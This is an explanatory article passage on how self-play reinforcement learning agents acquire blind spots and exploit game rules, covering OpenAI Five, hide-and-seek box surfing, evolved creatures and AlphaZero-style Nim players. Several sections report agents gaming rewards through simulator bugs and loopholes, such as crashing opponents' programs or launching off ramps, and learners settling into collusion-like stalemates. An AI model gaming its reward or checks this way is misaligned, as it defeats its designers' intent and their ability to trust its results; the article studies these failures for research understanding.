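OpenAI argued that the full game would make such problems unavoidable, since teams playing five against five normally go where their opponents don't expect them. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes with copies of one network, which had a memory that the 2017 Melee agent lacked. It trained for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

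The latest version played itself in 80% of training games and an older version in the other 20%. OpenAI used the older versions to prevent what it calls strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it only needs a narrow set of strategies to beat its latest predecessor.

The system didn't choose older versions evenly. Each stored version *i* had a quality score *q*ᵢ, and the probability of picking it was

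pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / (exp(q₁) + exp(q₂) + … + exp(q_N))

where *N* is the number of stored versions. If the old version won its game, its score stayed the same. If the current version won, the old version's score dropped:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

Every ten training iterations, the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there.

Suppose the pool holds two versions, an early one and a recent one, both with a score of 0. Each then has a 50% chance of being picked, and one win by the current version lowers the loser's score by 0.01 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.01. Suppose also that the current version beats the early one 95% of the time and the recent one 60% of the time.

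Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often the system picks each version, since a version picked half as often loses twice as much score per defeat. On average, each game against the pool therefore lowers a version's score by 0.01/N times the current version's win rate against it. After 1,000 such games, the early version's score has fallen by about 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.95 = 4.75, and the recent version's by about 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.60 = 3. The gap of 1.75 makes the recent version exp(1.75) ≈ 5.75 times as likely to be the next opponent, so it gets about 85% of the games and the early version 15%.

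The rule therefore mostly picks old versions that can still win. It also adjusts if the current version forgets how to beat an old one. If the current version suddenly lost every game to the early version, the early version's score would stop falling while the recent version's kept dropping, and the two scores would be equal again after about 580 more games against the pool.

However, the rule can only choose among policies that training has already produced. If no past version led creeps in circles around the map, the rule could not match the learner against an opponent that did, whatever the scores were.

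### Randomised training games

OpenAI also tried to widen the range of situations in training by changing the games themselves. It began doing this in March 2017 with its first agent, which, according to Peng, had to chase and kill a human's hero on a small circular island without dying. The agent beat simple scripted bots but did badly against people, who escaped by moving in ways it hadn't met in training. OpenAI then randomly varied the heroes' properties, so that a hero might move faster or slower than usual or sometimes fail to walk at all, and the agent started to beat people. Later, a tester who kept beating the one-on-one bot began to lose after OpenAI increased the randomisation.

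For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues list several kinds:

- Heroes started with random changes to their level, gold, armour, speed and other attributes.
- Each team consisted of random heroes from the pool.
- Item purchases followed a script, but training games swapped, added or removed some of the items, so that the agent met opponents with other builds.
- For part of the game, each hero had to stay in randomly chosen lanes or pay a penalty, because the agents had fallen into the habit of moving around as a group of five.
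- Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, had anywhere from no health to full health. Early agents always lost to it and would otherwise have learned never to go near it.

It is hard to tell how much each of these changes helped. Berner and colleagues trained with and without the lane assignments and found little benefit from them. The Roshan change did get the bots to attack Roshan, but Peng reports that in 2018 they wasted time checking its health and attacked whenever they saw a chance. The two successes of 2017 are before-and-after comparisons, and the agent had also had more training by the time it won.

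The earlier bot's losses also suggest that randomisation has limits. OpenAI Five took its randomisations from the one-on-one bot, so the agent that visitors beat at the 2017 tournament had probably trained with many of them. These included random changes to movement speed, yet the orb of venom and wind lace still gave visitors a useful speed advantage. The changes may have been too small, or speed may matter differently when a player plans the whole opening around it. Randomisation also doesn't address creep pulling, because a copy of the bot with unusual health or speed has the same rewards and still fights for the lane as before.

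The limited choice of heroes left another gap. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early progress by only about 20%. But when OpenAI trained for several weeks with pools of up to 25 heroes, the agent played the added heroes at only about the 95th percentile of human players and wasn't improving fast enough to be ready for the final matches. Early training results poorly predicted how quickly the agent would reach professional level.

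### Losses in 2018

OpenAI Five first played a strong human team in public on 5 August 2018. It won the first two games. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the bots' heroes, and they deliberately picked a bad combination. OpenAI's *OpenAI Five Benchmark* (2018) reports that the network predicted a 2.9% chance of winning before the game began, and it lost. In the games it won, OpenAI Five had picked its own heroes by comparing its predicted chances of winning for all 11 million possible match-ups, which kept it out of situations that it played badly.

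Later that month it lost to two professional line-ups at The International. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming beat it in about 52 minutes, and a group of Chinese stars beat it in about 46. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) notes that a third party had picked the heroes and that the opponents were much stronger than before. OpenAI had also switched to a normal courier only six days earlier. Until then, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which brought a steady supply of healing items and let the bots attack constantly. OpenAI doesn't believe this change caused the losses, although Peng reports that it made the bots play worse.

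Both teams also found situations that the bots couldn't handle. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes players trapping bots in places they didn't know how to leave. After the 5 August match, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had noted that the bots responded poorly when opponents turned invisible, and that OpenAI knew about this weakness. But OpenAI Five lost that August mostly to strong, conventional play. paiN, for example, won with a series of well-planned attacks late in the game.

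OpenAI responded mainly with more training. By April 2019 the agent had used eight times as much computing power as the August version, and it won 99.9% of its games against that version. On 13 April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OG had chosen an unorthodox line-up to attack what they saw as the bots' weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*.

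After the match, OG's captain N0tail predicted that his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. The machine-learning researcher Irpan quoted this remark and fully expected somebody to soon find a simple trick that the bots had trouble with.

### The Arena

OpenAI set out to check this. It acknowledged that it had known the one-on-one bot was open to clever strategies, and said it didn't know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five (OpenAI wrote this in April 2019, when announcing the test). From 18 to 21 April it ran the Arena, in which anyone could sign up to play. Berner and colleagues report the results:

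| | |
|---|---|
| Teams | 3,193 |
| Games | 7,257 |
| Wins for OpenAI Five | 7,215 |
| Wins in games that humans abandoned | 3,140 |
| Losses | 42 |
| Teams that beat it at least once | 29 |

The widely reported win rate of 99.4% counts abandoned games as wins. This is defensible, because people often quit when they were losing, or even right after an unfavourable choice of heroes. But those games provide little evidence about whether a tactic could have worked. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 games and lost 42, a loss rate of about 1%.

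OpenAI Five lost mostly to very good players. It first lost after 459 games, to a team that ONE Esports identifies as the Thai professional team Alpha Red. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the winning teams had 115 players with an average rating of 6,500. One team won ten games and the other 28 won 32 between them, so most of them beat OpenAI Five only once.

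The team with ten wins got them in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would manage that about once in 1,000 tries, so it had evidently found something repeatable. Its method, as ONE Esports describes it, went as follows:

1. Spread out and attack along separate lanes, avoiding fights against all five bots. Players call this split-pushing.
2. Kill the bots' creeps before they get near the base. Dota 2 makes buildings much tougher when no enemy creeps are close by, so this protects the team's own base from attack.
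3. Attack buildings and turn invisible to escape when the bots come to defend.
4. Buy items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroy the Ancient as soon as it is exposed. The bots were slow to defend it.

As with creep pulling, the humans here avoid the fights that the agent is best at and win by destroying buildings. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles and presumably fought plenty of them against its copies. The bots also didn't learn during the Arena, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, so a tactic that worked once kept working.

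But split-pushing is a standard human strategy, and it is difficult to carry out against opponents who punish every mistake. Players shared the bots' weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the weekend, but almost nobody won repeatedly. Creep pulling, by contrast, had helped players win all 50 prizes in a day.

Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots with hand-written rules. His conclusion is well supported for that weekend, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI Five had no serious weaknesses. ONE Esports also quotes him calling the scripted components, which included the order of item purchases and control of the courier, a "clear weakness" that more training wouldn't change. The search lasted only a little over three days, and the rules limited what people could try by excluding 100 heroes and the items that create illusions, which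 human players often use to attack several lanes at once.

A later experiment showed that an agent can be hard for people to exploit and still be highly exploitable. In May and June 2019, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five and beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and sides are chosen at random so that the value of the game is 0, OpenAI Five's exploitability is at least 0.96 out of a possible 1. As far as anyone has reported, Rerun won by playing better, not through a trick aimed at OpenAI Five.

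The 2017 and 2019 results do differ, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wider training. OpenAI estimates that the one-on-one bot used about 8 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is roughly 10²⁰ operations), while OpenAI Five used about 770. The game also changed from one-on-one to five-on-five. A single player can decide to run around with a trail of creeps, but five players have to coordinate an odd plan, and any of the five bots may happen to respond well. The early wand remains the clearest case in which more varied training fixed a weakness, though the team already knew what was missing.

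## How do agents come to exploit the rules of a game?

OpenAI's one-on-one bot cast razes from out of sight before its trainers knew that this kept the opponent's wand from charging. An agent can benefit from a rule without understanding it or noticing that it is odd. The reward depends on results, such as wins, and not on whether the agent got them the way the designers expected. If a random action happens to trigger a quirk of the game and good results follow, training makes that action more likely, just as it would for an ordinary attack.

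*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate programs and fill the next generation with randomly altered copies of the best ones. In one unusually clear example from 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format let it name squares extremely far away. Networks that chose such a square on their first move won a lot of games, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. A crash counted as a forfeit, which earned the network the same score as getting five in a row.

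That trick worked because of how the other students' programs stored the board. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have survived it, so the flaw was partly in the opponents' programs.

### What changes when the opponent learns too

In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it soon learns any exploit the agent finds. Suppose two copies each win half their games, and one discovers a quirk in the rules that wins 90% of games against an opponent who doesn't use it. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, games with the quirk average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 instead of 0, so training strongly reinforces its use. Before long both copies use it and the win rate returns to 50%. An agent that stopped using it would then lose 90% of its games, so both continue, and the win rate doesn't show that their play has changed.

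If the rules allow the opponent an easy counter to an exploit, the exploit stops giving an advantage and may disappear. Otherwise, it becomes a normal part of play or permanently shuts down part of the game. Two learners can also drift into a stalemate that neither has any immediate reason to leave.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-documented case is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI trained agents to play, using the training system behind OpenAI Five. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only the agent's own team can unlock it. At each step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if not, and the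 seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

The agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp, but they learned to use both because each side's latest success gave the other side a new problem. The game counts below are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the rest come from Baker and colleagues.

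| New behaviour | Side | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes and walls, and locking it | Hiders | 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the fort and jumping in | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena beforehand | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on top of a box to the fort ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million |
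| Locking all the boxes beforehand | Hiders | 458 million |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies to emerge once the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But after another 270 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena.

In the simulator, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. Grabbing an object ties the agent to it, so an agent that grabs the box under its feet and then moves takes the box with it. A person standing on a crate can't drag it along this way, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as their hands pull. Agents could move boxes like this from the first game, but presumably it offered no advantage until the hiders had locked the ramps, because carrying a ramp to the fort was much simpler.

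Locking every box was only partly successful as a defence. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider, but the hiders' average reward kept falling after they had learned the defence. Baker and colleagues think this is because locking every box takes time, and teams of one or two often ran out. Box surfing therefore remained a good strategy in some games, and in the rest the hiders had to keep using their preparation time to prevent it.

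The amount of computing a team uses also affects whether it will see an exploit. Each update in the main runs used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never learned to lock the ramps, let alone to surf. A small trial run that shows no exploits is therefore poor evidence that a simulator has none.

Other quirks were less welcome. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the company's post about the project, warns that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Packt Hub lists the examples:

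- In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran with it endlessly, if nothing penalised them for leaving the play area.
- Hiders abused the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area altogether.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air, an effect that OpenAI also tweeted about, according to Tech Monitor (2019).

To stop agents from running away, Baker and colleagues had to change the game. They gave agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the arena, they also penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would discourage the removal of ramps, though they don't give that as the reason. They report no patch or counter-strategy for the launches, but locking the ramps far from the fort ought to help against those too.

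Seekers probably couldn't have learned to counter the removal of the ramps through more self-play. The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp, so seekers who have lost both ramps can't get over a wall, however well they play, and couldn't have discovered box surfing. Box surfing extended the back-and-forth that makes self-play productive, whereas an exploit with no counter can end it.

### When both sides settle for little

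Self-play can also stall without any bug. For example, two novice agents in a fighting game might stand at opposite ends of the stage and do nothing, so that every match is a 0–0 tie. A skilled attack would earn more reward than a tie, but neither agent can make one yet, and a clumsy attack loses a little more often than it wins, for an average reward of −0.1. Training therefore discourages the early attempts from which the agents could learn to attack well. Since neither agent attacks, neither learns to defend, and any competent opponent from outside the training would beat both.

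Ficici and Pollack described "mediocre stable states" in 1998. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) cites them on the danger of an equilibrium in which "both sides cease to innovate", and contrasts it with the other common failure, the collapse of one side. Such an equilibrium can look like collusion even if the learners intend nothing. Sklar, Blair and Pollack, who wanted software tutors and human students to learn from each other, warned that collusion between them could make learning fail. For instance, a tutor rewarded for the student's correct answers could ask easy questions, and the student would have no reason to object.

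Some of the hide-and-seek runs look like a mediocre stable state, though Baker and colleagues don't describe them that way. With one hider, one seeker and no walls, the game went through only two stages of strategy, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. With random walls, the same one-against-one game went through all six stages. The crude shield strategy seems to have worked well enough to remove the pressure to build anything, although longer training might have changed the outcome.

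Ties aren't always a sign of stagnation, but they can hide serious weaknesses. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) evolved two sides against each other at the video game Pong, where matches often ended without a point. Two excellent players would produce the same score, because each would return every ball. But when Anne and colleagues entered the evolved players in a large tournament, even the most robust ones lost every point to some opponent.

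Stagnation isn't inevitable either. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair developed a competitive backgammon player with a method much cruder than modern reinforcement learning. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and improved it by simple hill-climbing, judging each network by how it did against another. Backgammon may be unusually well suited to such methods, because it has no draws for two players to settle for and the dice often put them in positions they wouldn't have chosen.

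Designers can discourage purely defensive play by making a stalemate worth less than a win. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, run in shared memory, and the aim is to be the last one running. A warrior can kill another by writing an illegal instruction where the other is about to execute. In a battle of two, 2 points are spread evenly over the length of the battle, and the warriors running at any moment split the points for that moment equally. If both survive to the end, each gets 1. If one kills the other at the halfway point, it gets 1.5 (0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second), and the loser gets 0.5. Surviving without killing still scores more than dying, so this scoring doesn't rule out cautious play, but a warrior that kills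 quickly scores almost twice as much as one that only survives.

### Is an exploit a fault?

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether something has gone wrong. A Core War champion wins in much the same way as the 1997 tic-tac-toe player, by making the opponent's program crash. That is the object of Core War, but it defeated the purpose of the tic-tac-toe tournament, which was to see whose program played best.

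Human players often like unintended techniques. In Melee, a character that dodges diagonally into the ground slides along it, and this "wavedash" has become a basic tournament skill. It takes practice, both players can use it, and it gives them more to think about. Box surfing is similar in that it requires several steps in the right order and gave the hiders a new problem that they could partly solve. Pushing the ramps out of the arena leaves the seekers with less to do, which is closer to what game designers mean by degenerate.

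OpenAI's researchers saw box surfing as both a success and a problem. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that they hadn't expected it to happen, "but it was exciting when it did." Their paper counts it as one of the six stages of emerging strategy and as evidence that competition can teach tool use, but the closing discussion lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should avoid.

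These judgements are compatible because they depend on different aims. Surfing is good play if the aim is to win this game in this simulator. But if the aim is to learn something useful elsewhere, the seekers have learned a false fact about how boxes move. Even then, part of the skill could carry over, since a seeker also has to fetch a box and line it up with a ramp.

The evidence that hide-and-seek taught transferable skills is fairly weak. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents that had started from scratch or had learned by exploring for its own sake. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the tasks. On a task that required remembering a starting position, agents from the last stage of hide-and-seek training did 20% better than agents from the first. But on tasks that required building with boxes, agents from the first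 stage, before any tool use, did about as well as those from later stages. All five tasks used the same kinds of objects and actions as the original game, so they couldn't show whether habits like surfing would cause trouble under different physics.

Outside researchers had similar doubts. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI company Nnaisense, told Quanta that he saw no groundbreaking methods and was sceptical that the result was useful. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to help them cope with unfamiliar situations.

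Experiments in Core War measured this difference more cleanly, though with opponents instead of physics. Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by humans. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%. Many had probably learned to beat only one opponent, like the Melee agents that lured the computer player off the stage.

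Kumar and colleagues then ran the process in rounds, with each new warrior evolving against the champions of earlier rounds. The warriors came to beat or tie with a growing share of human-written programs they had never faced, and one of the best reached a share of about 85%. Changing the opponents removed the reward for tricks that worked against only one of them, but it wouldn't remove the reward for exploiting a bug in the Core War simulator, because that would work equally well against every opponent.

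### Patching, penalising and forbidding

The most direct fix for a bug of that sort is to patch the simulator. Karl Sims had to do this repeatedly in 1994, when he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's simple step-by-step calculation of motion, which gave them free energy. Some jumping creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed the bugs, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. On the web page for his film *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims advertises the outtakes as "unexpected methods of cheating".

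Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in this, since the creatures found bugs that would otherwise have stayed in the software. But a patch fixes only the flaw someone has noticed. William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model to prevent this, but the next results broke another physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

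Changing the reward is usually easier than changing the physics, but the penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains from the exploit. In hide-and-seek, a hider scores 2 points more per step when hidden than when in view, over 144 scored steps. A single 10-point penalty for leaving the arena would be too small to deter a hider that could then stay out of sight for the rest of the game. A 10-point penalty for every step outside would always exceed the 2 points gained by hiding.

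A new reward may also have its own loophole. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, which looked like success until he watched the creatures. They were long poles with a heavy top that kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

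A penalty can change the details of a strategy without eliminating it, as Baker and colleagues found in a variant of hide-and-seek. The hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This strategy took about 70 billion steps of experience to emerge when hiders received a small penalty for being close to the walls after the preparation phase. It emerged twice as fast without the penalty and took twice as long when the penalty applied throughout the game. In the latter case, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box. The penalty was meant to keep hiders near the food and did not penalize trapping itself. A penalty for touching a seeker during the preparation phase would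 have been a fairer test.

Forbidding a move avoids the problem of choosing a penalty, but agents may find another way to get the same result. In the simpler version of the arena, agents couldn't lock ramps, so the hiders kept the ramp from the seekers by pulling it into their room and then blocking the doors with boxes. A rule against grabbing a box while standing on it would stop box surfing, but it would also eliminate the last two stages of strategy, and the seekers would still have an incentive to find another way over the wall.

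## Why does self-play leave some situations unlearned?

A self-play agent learns only from the situations that come up in its own games. The Melee agent's copies never crouched at the edge for long, and the Dota 2 bot's copies probably never led creeps in circles, so neither agent had experience with these tactics when people tried them. Longer training doesn't necessarily fill such gaps, and it can widen them because an agent that improves stops getting into some kinds of trouble.

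### How improvement narrows the training data

Let d(s) be the share of training positions in which situation s comes up, and let error(s) be how wrong the network's output is there. Training tries to reduce the average error, which is the sum over all situations of

d(s) × error(s)

If a situation never comes up, d(s) is 0. Even a large error there adds nothing to the total, so training does not correct it. The shares d(s) also change during training, because they depend on how the agent currently plays.

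*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a Nim board on which this effect is easy to calculate. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The board is [2,1,…,1], which has one heap of two counters and many heaps of one.

When only single counters are left, the players have no real choices. Each move removes one, so the player who has to move with an even number left will lose. The aim is therefore to leave the opponent an even number of single counters. With *k* single counters beside the heap of two, the winning move is:

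- if *k* is even, take both counters from the heap, which leaves *k*;
- if *k* is odd, take one counter from the heap, which leaves *k* + 1.

Suppose the game starts with 100 single counters. The winning opening is to take both counters from the heap of two, and every move after that is forced. An untrained agent moves more or less at random. In about a quarter of its games, the heap of two is still intact when only 50 single counters remain, so early training covers a wide range of *k*.

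That range soon shrinks, because taking a single counter while the heap of two is intact lets the opponent win, and training discourages it. If both players still make this mistake 5% of the time, ten mistakes in a row happen about once in 10^13 games. The trained agent encounters *k* = 100 in every game, 99 and 98 occasionally, and 90 almost never.

If someone sets up the position *k* = 57, the network produces an answer by extrapolating from the positions that occurred in training. Extrapolation often works in chess and Go, where similar positions tend to call for similar moves, but on this board one extra counter reverses the answer. A network that has memorised "take both" is wrong for every odd *k*, yet it almost never loses a game because of this. The early random games contained the evidence for the full rule, but the network would have had to learn the rule before those games stopped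 occurring, then retain it for a long period when it didn't affect the results.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, and an expert if it plays the best move in every position that can legally arise. On the [2,1,…,1] board, a champion needs one memorised move, while an expert needs to know whether *k* is odd or even. They compare such a champion to a fighter who is superb on open savanna and useless in the jungle, but who can always drag the fight onto the savanna.

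That board is an illustration; Zhou and Riis's experiments, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, used heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The winning rule for such boards also depends on parity. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move is losing when every column has an even number of ones. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. The nim-sum records whether each column is even or odd, and it is zero when every column is even.

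The agent, trained in the style of AlphaZero, combines a network with a search. The network outputs a policy, which suggests moves, and a value, which estimates who will win. The search uses both to examine possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as one visit.

| Heaps | Positions | Visits per move in training | Accuracy of the value output | Accuracy of the suggested moves |
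|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% | Well above random |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% | Smaller advantage over random |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | Around 50% | Close to random |

The agents generally kept improving against their earlier versions during training, although the seven-heap agent's rating levelled off after about 420 rounds. Their improvement was therefore little indication of how many positions they misjudged.

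The value accuracies are hard to interpret because most legal positions are wins for the player to move. With five heaps, exactly 384 of the 3,840 positions are losses, so a network that predicted a win for every position would also score 90%. With seven heaps, about 94% of positions are wins, and the network didn't learn even that imbalance. Self-play may be the cause. The players alternate and one of them wins, so the results label about half of the training positions as wins, a much smaller share than among all legal positions. The accuracy of the suggested moves is better evidence that the agents weren't experts.

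Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether self-play or the network caused the failure. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position, and trained them in the same way on five heaps. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and their suggested moves were right about twice as often as the network's, but their value estimates were no better. A table can't extrapolate, so self-play must have visited most of the positions on this small board. The network therefore failed to learn the right moves there even though self-play gave it the chance to.

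The second experiment used a version of the game in which each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. Parity no longer matters in this version, and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. The agent learned this strategy within ten rounds of training. This is weaker evidence, because the new game is much simpler and could be easier to learn for several reasons.

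### When search can make up for the network

A search can in principle correct a bad suggestion by looking further ahead. But it can't look at everything, so it relies on the network to choose where to look. AlphaZero-style programs give each move a score and explore the move with the highest one:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached after the move, and P is the probability that the policy gives the move. N is the total number of visits so far, n is the number that went to this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second part of the score is a bonus, which is largest for moves that have a high probability under the policy but few visits.

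Suppose the search's leading move has an average value of 0.3, c is 1.5, and an untried move counts as 0. Ignoring the leading move's own bonus, which soon becomes small, the search first tries the other move when 1.5 × P × √N exceeds 0.3. If the policy gives that move a 1% chance, this takes about 400 visits. At 0.01%, it takes about 4 million. After the first try, whether the search keeps returning to the move depends mainly on its Q, so the value output for the new position also has to be high. The search doesn't need this estimate when it can reach the end of the game, which is why these agents do better near the end.

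Zhou and Riis give an example with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. The winning move received one visit out of 65,536 in one search, and about nine out of 4.2 million in another. The search returns to moves that score well, so a single visit should have been enough to find the winning move if the value output had been correct. The value output was therefore probably wrong too, either about the winning move or about a losing move that the search visited more often.

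In another position, with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the search did recover. The four moves the policy rated highest all lost, and the winning move, taking the whole heap of ten, received only three of the first 1,024 visits. By 65,536 visits it had more than half of them, and by 4.2 million it had 99%. But training with six heaps used only 60 visits per move. With so few visits, the search would have missed the winning move, and the policy learns by copying the search. If the search rarely visits a move, the policy therefore gives it a lower probability in the next round, and the search then visits it even less.

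The value output also learns from the agent's own mistakes, because it is trained to predict game results. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how often this misleads it by comparing an AlphaZero-style Connect Four agent with a perfect solver. In 14% of the positions where the player to move would lose against perfect play, that player won because the opposing copy made a mistake, so the training data recorded a losing position as a win.

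Much stronger programs have similar problems, though less often. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method, on several positions:

- In one, White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The policy gave the sacrifice only 16% and preferred a knight move, but the search found the mate after 15 visits.
- Another was a pawn endgame that Zhou and Riis built to imitate a small game of Nim. The policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value output got the winning move right, so the search corrected the choice after three visits.
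- The last came from a real game against the chess program Stockfish. White had a forced checkmate in five moves, and Leela didn't find it after more than a million visits. A conventional chess search would find it almost instantly, according to Zhou and Riis.

In the last position, the policy gave the winning first move a fairly high probability, 16.5%. The search must have tried it many times, so the problem was probably a later move in the sequence, to which the network gave a low probability and a low value. These positions were hand-picked, so they don't show how often Leela makes such mistakes. Its strength in ordinary games suggests that the mistakes are rare there, or that its opponents seldom exploit them.

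### How much is the network's fault?

Lookup tables did better than the network with the same kind of training, which suggests that showing the network more positions wouldn't have been enough. *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) argues that the obstacle is the network's input.

Parity is unusually hard for a network to learn from examples because partial information about the input is useless. Someone who sees all but a corner of a chessboard still has a fair idea of who is winning, whereas someone who sees all but one heap in a large game of Nim can usually tell almost nothing. A network that learns by gradually picking up useful patterns therefore has no partial pattern to start from.

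Riis uses positions from the [2,1,…,1] board to prove a limit on networks with a fixed number of layers and weights drawn from a fixed, limited set of values. As the number of heaps grows, no such network can always find the winning move from the current position alone unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. This would hold even if the network had seen every position in training.

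But a network that also sees the previous position can use a shortcut. Take heaps of 3, 5 and 6, with the opponent to move:

| | Heap sizes | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opponent's move | 3, 5, 6 | 011, 101, 110 |
| The opponent takes one from the heap of 5 | 3, 4, 6 | 011, 100, 110 |
| The agent takes one from the heap of 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 010, 100, 110 |

At first, every column has two ones, so the opponent is losing. The opponent's move changes the last column, and the agent wins by making another move that changes the same column. The agent can find this move by comparing the positions before and after the opponent's move, without counting the ones across the whole board, so the number of heaps hardly matters.

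Riis tested this with 20 heaps and a million examples of correct replies. A network that saw only the current position stayed near chance, while one with the same design that also saw the previous position became almost perfect. Both learned from correct examples instead of their own games, so self-play can't have caused the first network's failure.

The shortcut preserves a win that the agent already has, but it doesn't help an agent that starts from an arbitrary position with no previous move to look at. The improved network on its own is therefore closer to a champion than to an expert. Riis argues that a search could fill this gap by trying each possible first move and playing out the rest with the shortcut. He does not claim that self-play would discover this method.

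Whether adding earlier positions helps also seems to depend on the game. Kong and colleagues added them to the agent's input in Chomp, where players take turns biting a rectangular block out of a chocolate bar and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. On a 10 × 11 board, the agent matched the solver's moves 46% of the time with the extra input and 47% without it. On a 9 × 10 board, it did worse with the extra input, matching 48% of the time compared with 61% without it. Kong and colleagues suggest that earlier positions help in Nim because a move changes only one heap, whereas a bite in Chomp affects a large part of the board.

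Kong and colleagues had more success when they let the solver provide some of the correct moves during training. On the 10 × 11 board, the resulting agent played 60 full games against itself without a mistake. But when they gave it 35 positions reached by random moves, it chose a correct move in only 29. This is close to what Zhou and Riis describe as a champion that isn't an expert, although games against itself are a weaker test than games against all opponents.

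The 9 × 10 board gave the opposite result. There, the solver-assisted agent was right in all 34 random positions but made a mistake in 26 of its 60 full games. One possible reason is that random bites remove a lot of chocolate, so many of the test positions may have been small and easy. With so few positions, neither result is precise.

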